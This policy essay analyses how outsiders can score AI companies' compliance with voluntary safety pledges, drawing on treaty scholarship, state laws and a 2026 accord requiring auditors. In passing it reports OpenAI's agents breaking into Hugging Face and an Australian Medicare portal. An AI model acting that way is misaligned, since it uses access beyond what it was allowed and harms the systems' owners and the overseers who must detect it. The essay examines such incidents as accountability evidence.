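The Future of Life Institute handles missing evidence differently. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' survey answers. Seven experts graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. A score of 4.0 is an A and anything below 0.7 is an F.

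| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The reviewers judged companies against absolute standards, so the index isn't a compliance score. Five of the nine companies didn't sign both pledges. Alibaba and DeepSeek signed neither, and Mistral, xAI and Z.ai signed only the Seoul one. For risk assessment, the institute says it looks at what companies have implemented rather than what they have promised.

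The four companies that didn't answer the survey also have the four lowest scores. Companies with little to show may prefer not to answer, or reviewers may have marked these four down because there was less evidence to go on. Not answering also lowers a company's score directly, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. But a company that answers can still score low. Z.ai answered and finished only a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba, which didn't.

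In its comments on xAI, the Future of Life Institute treats missing evidence as a finding. It writes that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and recommends that the company build one, which assumes that it doesn't have one. That assumption may be true, and xAI had the chance to correct the record. The institute is more careful about Google DeepMind, writing that it "remains unclear" which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

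Expert judgement has an advantage over a yes-or-no rule because a reviewer can treat silence about a bounty as damning and silence about alarm settings as normal. But outsiders can't check how the reviewers made these judgements. Although the institute publishes its evidence, it keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody else can calculate how far the seven reviewers agreed or find the kind of error that readers can find in Wang and colleagues' study by using its indicator table.

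The letter grades also exaggerate some differences and hide others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, although OpenAI is 0.02 points short of a C+ and Google DeepMind is 0.01 points above a C-.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in the same order in both rankings, except that the top two are swapped. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because publishing a lot raises a company's score in both. The institute warns that the reassuring public messages of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from what the companies do, and that their stated commitments are therefore an unreliable guide to their safety practices.

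## What happens to a depth score when part of a pledge is invisible?

A depth score is meant to measure how much a pledge changed what a company does. Even a complete and accurate compliance score can't show this, because a company may keep every promise by promising only what it was already doing. Measuring depth requires comparing what the company does with what it would have done without the pledge, and outsiders can't make that comparison if they can't see what the company does.

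### Why good compliance may mean little

Scholars had this argument about treaties in the 1990s. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that states seldom violate their agreements deliberately, and traced most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, limited capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help.

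In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply with treaties. But they argued that states choose which treaties to make, and that most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway.

They compare this to a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts. After a 75% cut in rehearsals, orchestras in her district still make as few mistakes as those in a rival district, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play, and a count of mistakes doesn't measure how hard the music was.

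Downs and colleagues also modelled why demanding agreements need enforcement. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. Each can gain by cheating, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The only deterrent is that the other country will retaliate by raising its own tariffs for a while. A 5% cut holds if this retaliation lasts two rounds, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

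The deterrent also depends on the other country noticing the cheating, because it can't punish a breach it doesn't see. A demanding promise about hidden conduct is therefore especially hard to sustain. AI companies face a similar temptation to cheat, because rivals can undercut them by spending less on safety, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

The record of the AI pledges partly supports both sides. Ambiguity explains much of the dispute over GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's failure to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face seems to have come from limited capacity. But Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its general promise to hold models back, which is the kind of motive Downs and colleagues emphasise.

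The two sides are also closer than they first seem. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that states need not sign treaties that conflict with their interests. They also mention that members of the whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, companies that signed the White House pledge in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the study suggests that the first group's business practices were a better match for the commitments. If so, part of that group's higher score reflects how little the pledge required of those companies.

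### Three numbers behind a depth score

Suppose a company promised that only employees who need its model weights would be able to copy them. When it signed, 500 employees could copy them. Today 150 can, but only 100 need to. The company has broken its promise, because 50 more people than necessary can copy the weights.

Compliance can't reveal how deep a promise was, because it compares what the company does with what it promised and ignores the *baseline*, which is what the company would have done otherwise. If the company would have left all 500 people with access, the pledge required it to remove 400, and it removed 350. If fear of spies would have led it to cut the number to 160 anyway, the pledge required it to remove only 60 more, and it removed 10. The breach is 50 people in both cases.

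In this example, outsiders know the rule but none of the numbers. When a provision is hidden, they can't see what the company does now. They usually can't see what it did before it signed either, and that is the natural starting point for estimating the baseline.

Outsiders have better evidence about visible provisions. For example, the promise to publish a safety framework required nothing new from Anthropic, which already had one, but much more from a company that had never written one. The same pledge can therefore have a different depth for each company that signs it.

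Even with good records, the baseline is an estimate. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the parties signed, or from the trend before that, and admit that both methods are crude. The nuclear arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, for example, cut Soviet weapons deeply compared with earlier Soviet behaviour, but the political system that had produced that behaviour soon disappeared.

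A July 2023 baseline is similarly doubtful for AI companies in 2026, because customers and new laws would have changed their practices anyway. For instance, the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework adds little for the largest developers now that California's SB 53 requires them to publish one.

### Two pledges, one of them half hidden

Suppose we score each provision from 0 to 3 by how much change it requires: 0 for none, 1 for a minor change, 2 for a substantial change, and 3 for a major change, such as giving up a profitable product.

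Pledge A has four visible provisions, each scored 1.5, so its mean is 1.5. Pledge B has two visible provisions, each scored 1, and two hidden ones that could have any score from 0 to 3. Its mean is therefore between (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5 and (1 + 1 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.0.

| Treatment of the hidden provisions | Pledge A | Pledge B | Which is deeper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.5 | 1.0 | A |
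| Count each as 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Guess 1.5, the middle of the scale | 1.5 | 1.25 | A |
| Guess 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | B |
| Give the full range | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.0 | Unknown |

B is deeper only if its hidden provisions average more than 2. The first three methods all rank A as deeper, but each assumes an average below 2, so their agreement isn't evidence that A is deeper. Leaving the hidden provisions out gives the same result as assuming they are exactly as deep as the visible ones. The methods can also disagree. If A's provisions each scored 0.75, B would rank as deeper with its hidden provisions left out, but shallower with them counted as 0.

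Each of these choices biases the score. If hidden provisions are left out, a government gets no credit for obtaining a demanding promise on security, and a company gets no penalty for offering an empty one. Counting them as 0 is worse for the government, because B would score 1.0 on its visible provisions alone, and adding two hidden promises that transformed the companies' security would lower that to 0.5. Guessing makes the ranking depend on the scorer's opinion of AI companies.

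A scorer who claims to know nothing about the hidden provisions, and so treats every value as equally likely, still has to decide whether the two hidden scores are related. If they are independent, the possible pairs fill a square of area 3 × 3 = 9, and the pairs that put B ahead, those with a sum above 4, fill a triangle of area 2. B then has a 2/9 chance of being deeper, or about 22%. If the two scores always rise and fall together, the chance is one in three.

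### Are the hidden promises the costly ones?

The errors may not cancel out across a pledge, because the more demanding promises may also be the ones outsiders can't see. Suppose a pledge has six visible promises with a depth of 0.5 each and four hidden ones with a depth of 2.5 each, and companies keep 90% of the visible promises and 40% of the hidden ones.

Outsiders would calculate a compliance rate of 90%, but the true rate would be (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4) / 10, or 70%. Companies would have made only 6.7 of the 13 points of change the pledge required, a depth-weighted rate of about 52%. Outsiders would still calculate 90% if the hidden provisions required no change, so they can learn almost nothing about the pledge's depth from that figure.

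The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s comes close to this pattern. Downs and colleagues describe it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan often broke it secretly, and one historian they cite argues that the United States missed most of the violations. A compliance rate based on what American officials knew would have been far too high.

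The equipment rule for oil tankers is a counterexample, because shipowners followed it despite the expense. Downs and colleagues attribute this partly to enforcement, since detention in port cost a tanker's operator about $20,000 a day. A visible promise can be deep if someone can punish a breach, but the AI pledges set no penalties.

The promises in the AI pledges only partly fit the pattern. Outsiders can't see how companies limit access to model weights, and those limits may be burdensome. They can see the reports on capabilities, which probably changed little about what companies do.

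Red-teaming doesn't fit so well, because it is mostly hidden but wasn't new. Days after the first companies signed, the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already did red-teaming. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, expected in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the signatories would test their models before release with or without a pledge. The promise could still be deep if it led them to test more or use more independent experts, but outsiders rarely know how much testing a company did before or after signing.

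Deeper promises are plausibly harder to see, but nobody has shown this for these pledges. Even if they aren't, looking only at visible provisions can change how companies rank. In the study by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 25 to 24 on all 30 indicators, but Anthropic leads by 13 to 11 on the 13 that concern bounties, watermarking and public reporting. Neither count measures depth, because a company gets the same credit for continuing an old practice as for starting a new one.

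### Does effort move to what outsiders measure?

Publishing scores could make companies do worse at the work outsiders can't see. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) examines how to pay people who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. It discusses paying teachers according to their pupils' test results, which critics feared would lead teachers to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

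In a simple version of their model, the worker doesn't mind financial risk and the employer can measure only one of two tasks. The best reward for that task is then

reward = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same value for the unmeasured task. The number *k* is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. Suppose *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 2. If *k* is 0.25, the best reward is 0.5, and if *k* is 0.5, the employer should offer no reward. Sometimes the two tasks help each other, which makes *k* negative. If *k* is −0.25, the best reward is 1.5.

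For AI companies, the measured task might be publishing model cards, and the unmeasured task might be protecting model weights. The reward would be a better public score. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on openness, describes itself as a way to shape companies as well as measure them. According to research that Wang and colleagues cite, an older index of technology companies' respect for users' rights helped campaigners. But a better score is probably a much weaker incentive than a teacher's bonus, because no company's revenue depends directly on it.

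The other condition is that the tasks compete, and whether they do varies from promise to promise. A company can't honestly report the results of adversarial tests without running some, so rewarding these reports should encourage red-teaming. Model cards and security compete more for money than for people's time, since different specialists do the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, so that rewards for the first kind don't draw effort away from the second.

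The evidence on the pledges is consistent with their theory but doesn't confirm it. Companies score better on visible indicators than on hidden ones, but a single set of scores can't show whether companies moved effort from one task to another. To tell, outsiders would need to know what companies spent on security and on reporting before and after the first scores appeared.

After outsiders exposed some of its agents' break-ins, OpenAI carried out an expensive search of its records. This suggests that public attention can redirect a company's effort, but it doesn't suggest that any hidden safety work suffered.

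A company can also raise its score through better writing, without moving any effort away from security. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this kind of behaviour Goodhart's law, where companies work towards the metric instead of the result it was supposed to measure.

### Can the text alone reveal the depth?

Both pledges are public, so a scorer could try to judge their depth by reading them. This works when one promise includes everything in another and adds something. For any model that both pledges cover, the White House promise to publish a report for every significant new release is at least as deep as the Seoul promise to report publicly on capabilities, whatever a company did before it signed.

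Most promises don't overlap so neatly. Readers can't tell from the text whether limiting access to weights is a bigger change than publishing a safety framework, because that depends on what the company was already doing.

A text can also look more demanding than it is. The SALT II agreement of 1979 required significant cuts in missile launchers and bombers. But according to Downs and colleagues, it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%, and its limits were remarkably compatible with what both superpowers had planned. Only someone who knew those plans could have seen how little the agreement required.

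Strict wording is especially weak evidence when outsiders can't see what the pledge covers, because a company that doubts it will keep a promise risks less by signing if nobody is likely to catch it breaking that promise.

### What if companies keep hidden promises anyway?

A company may keep a promise that nobody can check, perhaps to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. Governments sometimes do something similar. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so a special legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each test against detailed rules. Chayes and Chayes report that officials applied these classified rules conscientiously, although no Soviet lawyer had seen them. But Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

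Chayes and Chayes also argue that large organisations tend to follow an established rule because reconsidering it takes time and effort. Once an AI company has written a limit on access to model weights into its security policy, staff may enforce it for years without thinking about outsiders. It would therefore be wrong to assume that a company has broken every promise outsiders cannot check.

The reason for complying affects the depth. If a company protects its weights because a theft would ruin it or expose it to lawsuits, it would probably have done so without the pledge. Compliance may be perfect and depth close to 0. If another company tightened its security because it had made a public promise and feared that a leak would reveal it had broken that promise, the pledge caused the change. Outsiders usually can't tell these two companies apart. Evidence that companies have strong reasons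 of their own to behave well should raise an outsider's estimate of compliance and lower the estimate of depth.

### Is it enough to report a range?

Reporting a range at least avoids inventing a number, as it does for compliance scores, and is sometimes enough to rank the pledges. If pledge A had scored 2.1 instead of 1.5, it would be deeper than B no matter what B's hidden provisions required.

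However, the width of a range is a poor guide to how much outsiders know. Suppose the drafters of pledge B add four easy, visible promises, each scoring 1. B's range shrinks from 0.5–2.0 to 0.75–1.5, although nobody has learned anything about its hidden promises. B can also no longer score higher than A, even if B's hidden promises are the most demanding in either pledge.

A range is more useful when reported with the scores of the individual provisions and the point at which the ranking would change. In the original example, B is deeper than A only if its hidden provisions average more than 2, the score for a substantial change, so an investigator would look for evidence that they do. If an auditor established that one of the hidden provisions required only a minor change, a score of 1, B could at best tie with A, even if the other scored 3.

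## What has made, or could make, more provisions checkable?

When outsiders can't see whether a company is keeping a provision, the evidence has to come from someone who can: the company, its staff, an official or an auditor. Some remedies draw on each of these sources, and they differ in which scores they raise and for which observers.

| Remedy | Provisions it helps most | Likely effect on access scores | Main cost |
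|---|---|---|---|
| Standard progress report | Passing on warnings (White House 2), giving governments private details (Seoul VII) | From 0 to 1 for journalists and researchers | Staff time |
| State laws | Safety frameworks, model reports | Few changes, but firmer deadlines and penalties | Legal work and enforcement |
| Whistleblower protection | Internal testing, risk thresholds, model weights | From 1 to 2 for state officials, if staff come forward | Mistaken reports, some leaked secrets |
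| Auditor with a published verdict | Internal testing, risk thresholds, model weights | From 1 to 2 for journalists and researchers | Fees, and more people who know the secrets |

### A progress report on every commitment

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on what they did under each commitment, and Anthropic's public page of commitments is an existing example. A standard form would go further by asking every signatory the same questions about every provision:

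- whether the provision applied to the company, and if not, why;
- what the company did, with dates and the models concerned;
- who outside the company could confirm it;
- whether the company has withheld anything, and on what grounds.

Wang and colleagues could have used the companies' answers to the first question instead of awarding 35 credits by default. Answers to the second would have shown whether Nvidia and Salesforce claim to use their own insider-threat tools. A blank answer would also be easier to notice than a topic missing from hundreds of scattered documents.

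The form alone can't raise a score above 1, because the company fills it in. But precise answers are easier to disprove. The employees involved could more easily dispute "twelve employees tested the final version for nine days in March" than "we red-team our models," which is compatible with almost anything.

A company could also easily prove that a plan existed on a certain date. It would run the document through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code, and publish the code. Changing even one comma in the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. When the company later published the plan, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the plan hadn't changed. If OpenAI had done this with its launch schedule for GPT-6 Astra, outsiders could now compare the schedule with the actual release and check the claim of a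 delay. A dishonest company could publish codes for several schedules and reveal only the convenient one, so each company would have to be limited to one code per model.

### Three state laws

Three American states now have laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, as companies promised to do in Seoul.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
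| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of its kind in any state.

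The laws raise few access scores, because anyone could already see whether a framework or a model report existed. They mainly settle questions that the pledges left open. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish its report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after release, which would be hard to defend under that rule. Google might still have argued that an "experimental" release didn't count, since the law exempts models that a company shares primarily to develop or evaluate them. That would be difficult to argue about a product offered to hundreds of millions of people.

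SB 53 also replaces "overall more powerful" with a threshold of more than 10²⁶ computing operations used to train a model, counting later fine-tuning. This standard is much clearer, but companies rarely publish how many operations they used, so outsiders often have to estimate. In a case like GPT-4.1, the dispute would be about how much computing power the company used, rather than which frontier the text means.

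The law's treatment of secrets is a more useful model for future pledges. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, which Seoul paragraph VII does not require companies to disclose, and the attorney general can later ask to see the full version.

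Incident reports help officials more than the public. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public records law doesn't cover them. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without names.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's agent hurt nobody when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal, so it may well be that the company did not have to report the breach to California. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a rule with the same 15-day deadline and a definition that covered the breach would have required a report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before the company emailed Australia.

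The federal government has also asked for incident reports, but without a law requiring them. In October, its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. A watchdog such as the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking the law, can publish its evidence but must then wait for the attorney general to act. The state laws may not last, either. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules, and that President Trump still opposes federal legislation that might replace them.

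### Staff, courts and investors

Employees can see most of what outsiders cannot. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

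SB 53 can cover some voluntary pledges because it requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. A tester who saw the company skip an evaluation required by that framework could therefore report a violation of law. The tester would have a weaker case if the company had broken only a White House promise that its framework doesn't include.

SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover talking to journalists, who have so far been the main audience for employees' accounts. Duball relays a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that staff concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models went unheeded months before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 would not protect an employee who gave emails like these to a newspaper. Whistleblower protection could therefore help a state government check internal testing without helping the public do so. Extending it to disclosures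 to the press would help journalists, but it would also lead to more leaked trade secrets and more mistaken public accusations.

Lawsuits can expose internal records without a whistleblower. According to Duball, a class action over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI violated a Californian law against unauthorised access to computers. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, OpenAI may have to hand over documents that no pledge requires it to disclose. The case could also end in a settlement that keeps them private.

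Companies that sell shares to the public have another reason to be careful, because American law penalises misleading statements to investors. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of harm from its models' autonomous capabilities. Such warnings are more credible than a reassuring blog post, but a prospectus covers risks to investors and won't normally address each of a company's safety pledges.

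### The 2026 accord and its deadlines

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes further than the two older pledges by requiring an outside auditor. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft signed both older pledges but are not among the six.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page text. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check these controls, and an independent auditor or evaluator should assess them. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

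The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the White House announced five dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The table scores the dated promises and two undated ones on the same scale as the older pledges.

| Promise | Due | Journalists and researchers | US government | Sufficiency standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | 2 | 2 | Clear but low |
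| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | 3 if the company names it, otherwise 1 | 3 if the company names it, otherwise 1 | Partial |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | 3 | 3 | Clear on the date, partial on the content |
| Have minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | 1 | 1 | Partial |
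| Have the auditor assess whether the controls work | None | 1 | 1 or 2 | Partial |
| Work to ensure that models don't access systems in unintended ways | None | 2 | 2 | Partial |

Outsiders can easily check the roadmap, because the promise is to announce it. They can also check whether a company has hired an auditor if it names the firm, since the firm can confirm it. They can find some evidence of an internal team, such as job adverts and the names of its leaders, but a team of two would arguably satisfy the promise.

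The standards due in January are much harder to judge, because nobody has defined "minimum" and a company could adopt standards without publishing them. The commitment to a board review is worded even more loosely. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, so missing that date would not break a firm promise.

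The last promise in the table scores 2 because the victim of a break-in by a company's model may notice it before the company does, as Hugging Face did. But one break-in wouldn't prove that the company had broken its promise. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports only that the companies said they would work to ensure their models don't carry out break-ins, and a company could do that work and still fail to prevent one.

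The deadlines are in an odd order. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December will have an auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit. Its board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. That first review could easily take place before the auditor has found anything, since even the lightest audits proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* typically last a few weeks. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the deadlines had passed by 6 December.

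President Trump told reporters that the companies are "really going to be policing each other" under the accord, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. A rival has the skills to judge a company's work and a commercial reason to expose a breach. But it can't see the company's internal controls any better than a researcher can, and it may keep quiet to avoid the same scrutiny. The Straits Times reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. If such a board could read the auditors' reports, the government's score for their findings would be a 2.

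### Who pays the auditor, and what may it see?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions, which is why the promise to hire an auditor has only a partial sufficiency standard.

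The company pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of companies break a promise and that a careful auditor detects and reports 80% of the breaches, with no false alarms. A company that passes then has a 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or 8%, chance of being in breach. If the auditor stays quiet about half the breaches it finds, the chance rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.70), or 20%, but outsiders see the same published verdict.

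Good evidence from another industry suggests that who pays auditors affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but so few firms are qualified to audit them that random assignment would make less difference than it did in Gujarat.

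Desai's own proposals are more modest. Auditors would disclose their business relationships before starting, use defined criteria, and submit to an independent review of their work. They would face particular scrutiny if they assessed controls they had helped design. Desai also points out that the job requires two kinds of expertise that are seldom found together. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine an organisation's controls and evidence. One recent attempt to combine the two pairs SOC 2, a standard examination of how a firm protects its customers' data, with a certificate for AI agents that involves new technical tests every quarter.

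An audit, like a security certificate, may leave out the most important systems, so the auditor's access matters as much as its independence. In 2026, outside evaluators with deep access to OpenAI found gaps that no public document had shown. An auditor with that kind of access could check the list of people who can copy the weights, or compare the tests a company planned with the tests it ran.

None of this helps journalists and researchers unless the auditor is allowed to publish. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers that Mascellino describes includes a public report. A contract could require the auditor to publish whether the company kept each provision, broke it or didn't provide enough evidence, and what the audit left out. The company could ask for redactions but not change the verdict. Publishing these findings would raise the public's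 score for the security of model weights from 1 to 2, but not to 3, because readers would still be relying on the auditor's reading of evidence they can't see.

Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford audits this thorough and argues that requirements should match the risks. For the Seoul and White House pledges, that would mean first auditing the few companies with the most capable models.

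### Do checkable promises have to be shallow?

The main objection to making provisions more checkable is that companies won't sign demanding promises if outsiders can catch them breaking one, and will instead offer to publish a document or appoint a team. The accord gives this view some support, since its firmest deadlines are for hiring, forming and announcing things, while the review of whether the company complied is only an aim.

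SB 53 could have a similar effect. It requires companies to follow their own frameworks but lets them decide how strict those frameworks are. A company that writes "we will not deploy a model above this threshold" takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we will consider appropriate measures". The law limits this a little by requiring every framework to address certain subjects, such as thresholds, outside assessments and the security of unreleased weights.

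Whether it is worth replacing a demanding hidden promise with an easier visible one depends on how often companies would keep each. The hidden promise in the earlier example has a depth of 2.5 and companies keep it 40% of the time, so on average it produces 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 point of change. A visible promise that companies keep 90% of the time produces more only if its depth is above 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. A promise to delay a release until the safety report is ready might reach that depth, but a promise to publish something the company already has would fall far short of it.

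But drafters can keep the demanding promise and let an auditor check it in private. If the audits raised compliance with this hidden promise from 40% to 70%, the promise would produce 1.75 points of change, more than a visible promise of depth 1.1 could produce even if every company kept it.

Private checking also lets a company make a precise promise without revealing anything useful to a thief. The company could give the auditor a confidential annex that allows only, say, 120 named people to access the weights and requires an alarm within ten minutes of any unusual copying. The public would see only whether the company met those terms.

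The public would not know how demanding the annex was, though, and a company could pass every year by setting itself easy targets. The auditor could reduce this risk by reporting whether the company had loosened any target since the previous audit, and whether the targets were stricter than its practice when it signed. The second comparison would give outsiders some of the evidence about depth that they now lack.

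Private checking can't help with promises that set no standard, such as the one to assign "sufficient" resources. The drafters have to decide what they want before anyone can check those promises, and the signatories quite possibly agreed to the vague wording because they had not decided.
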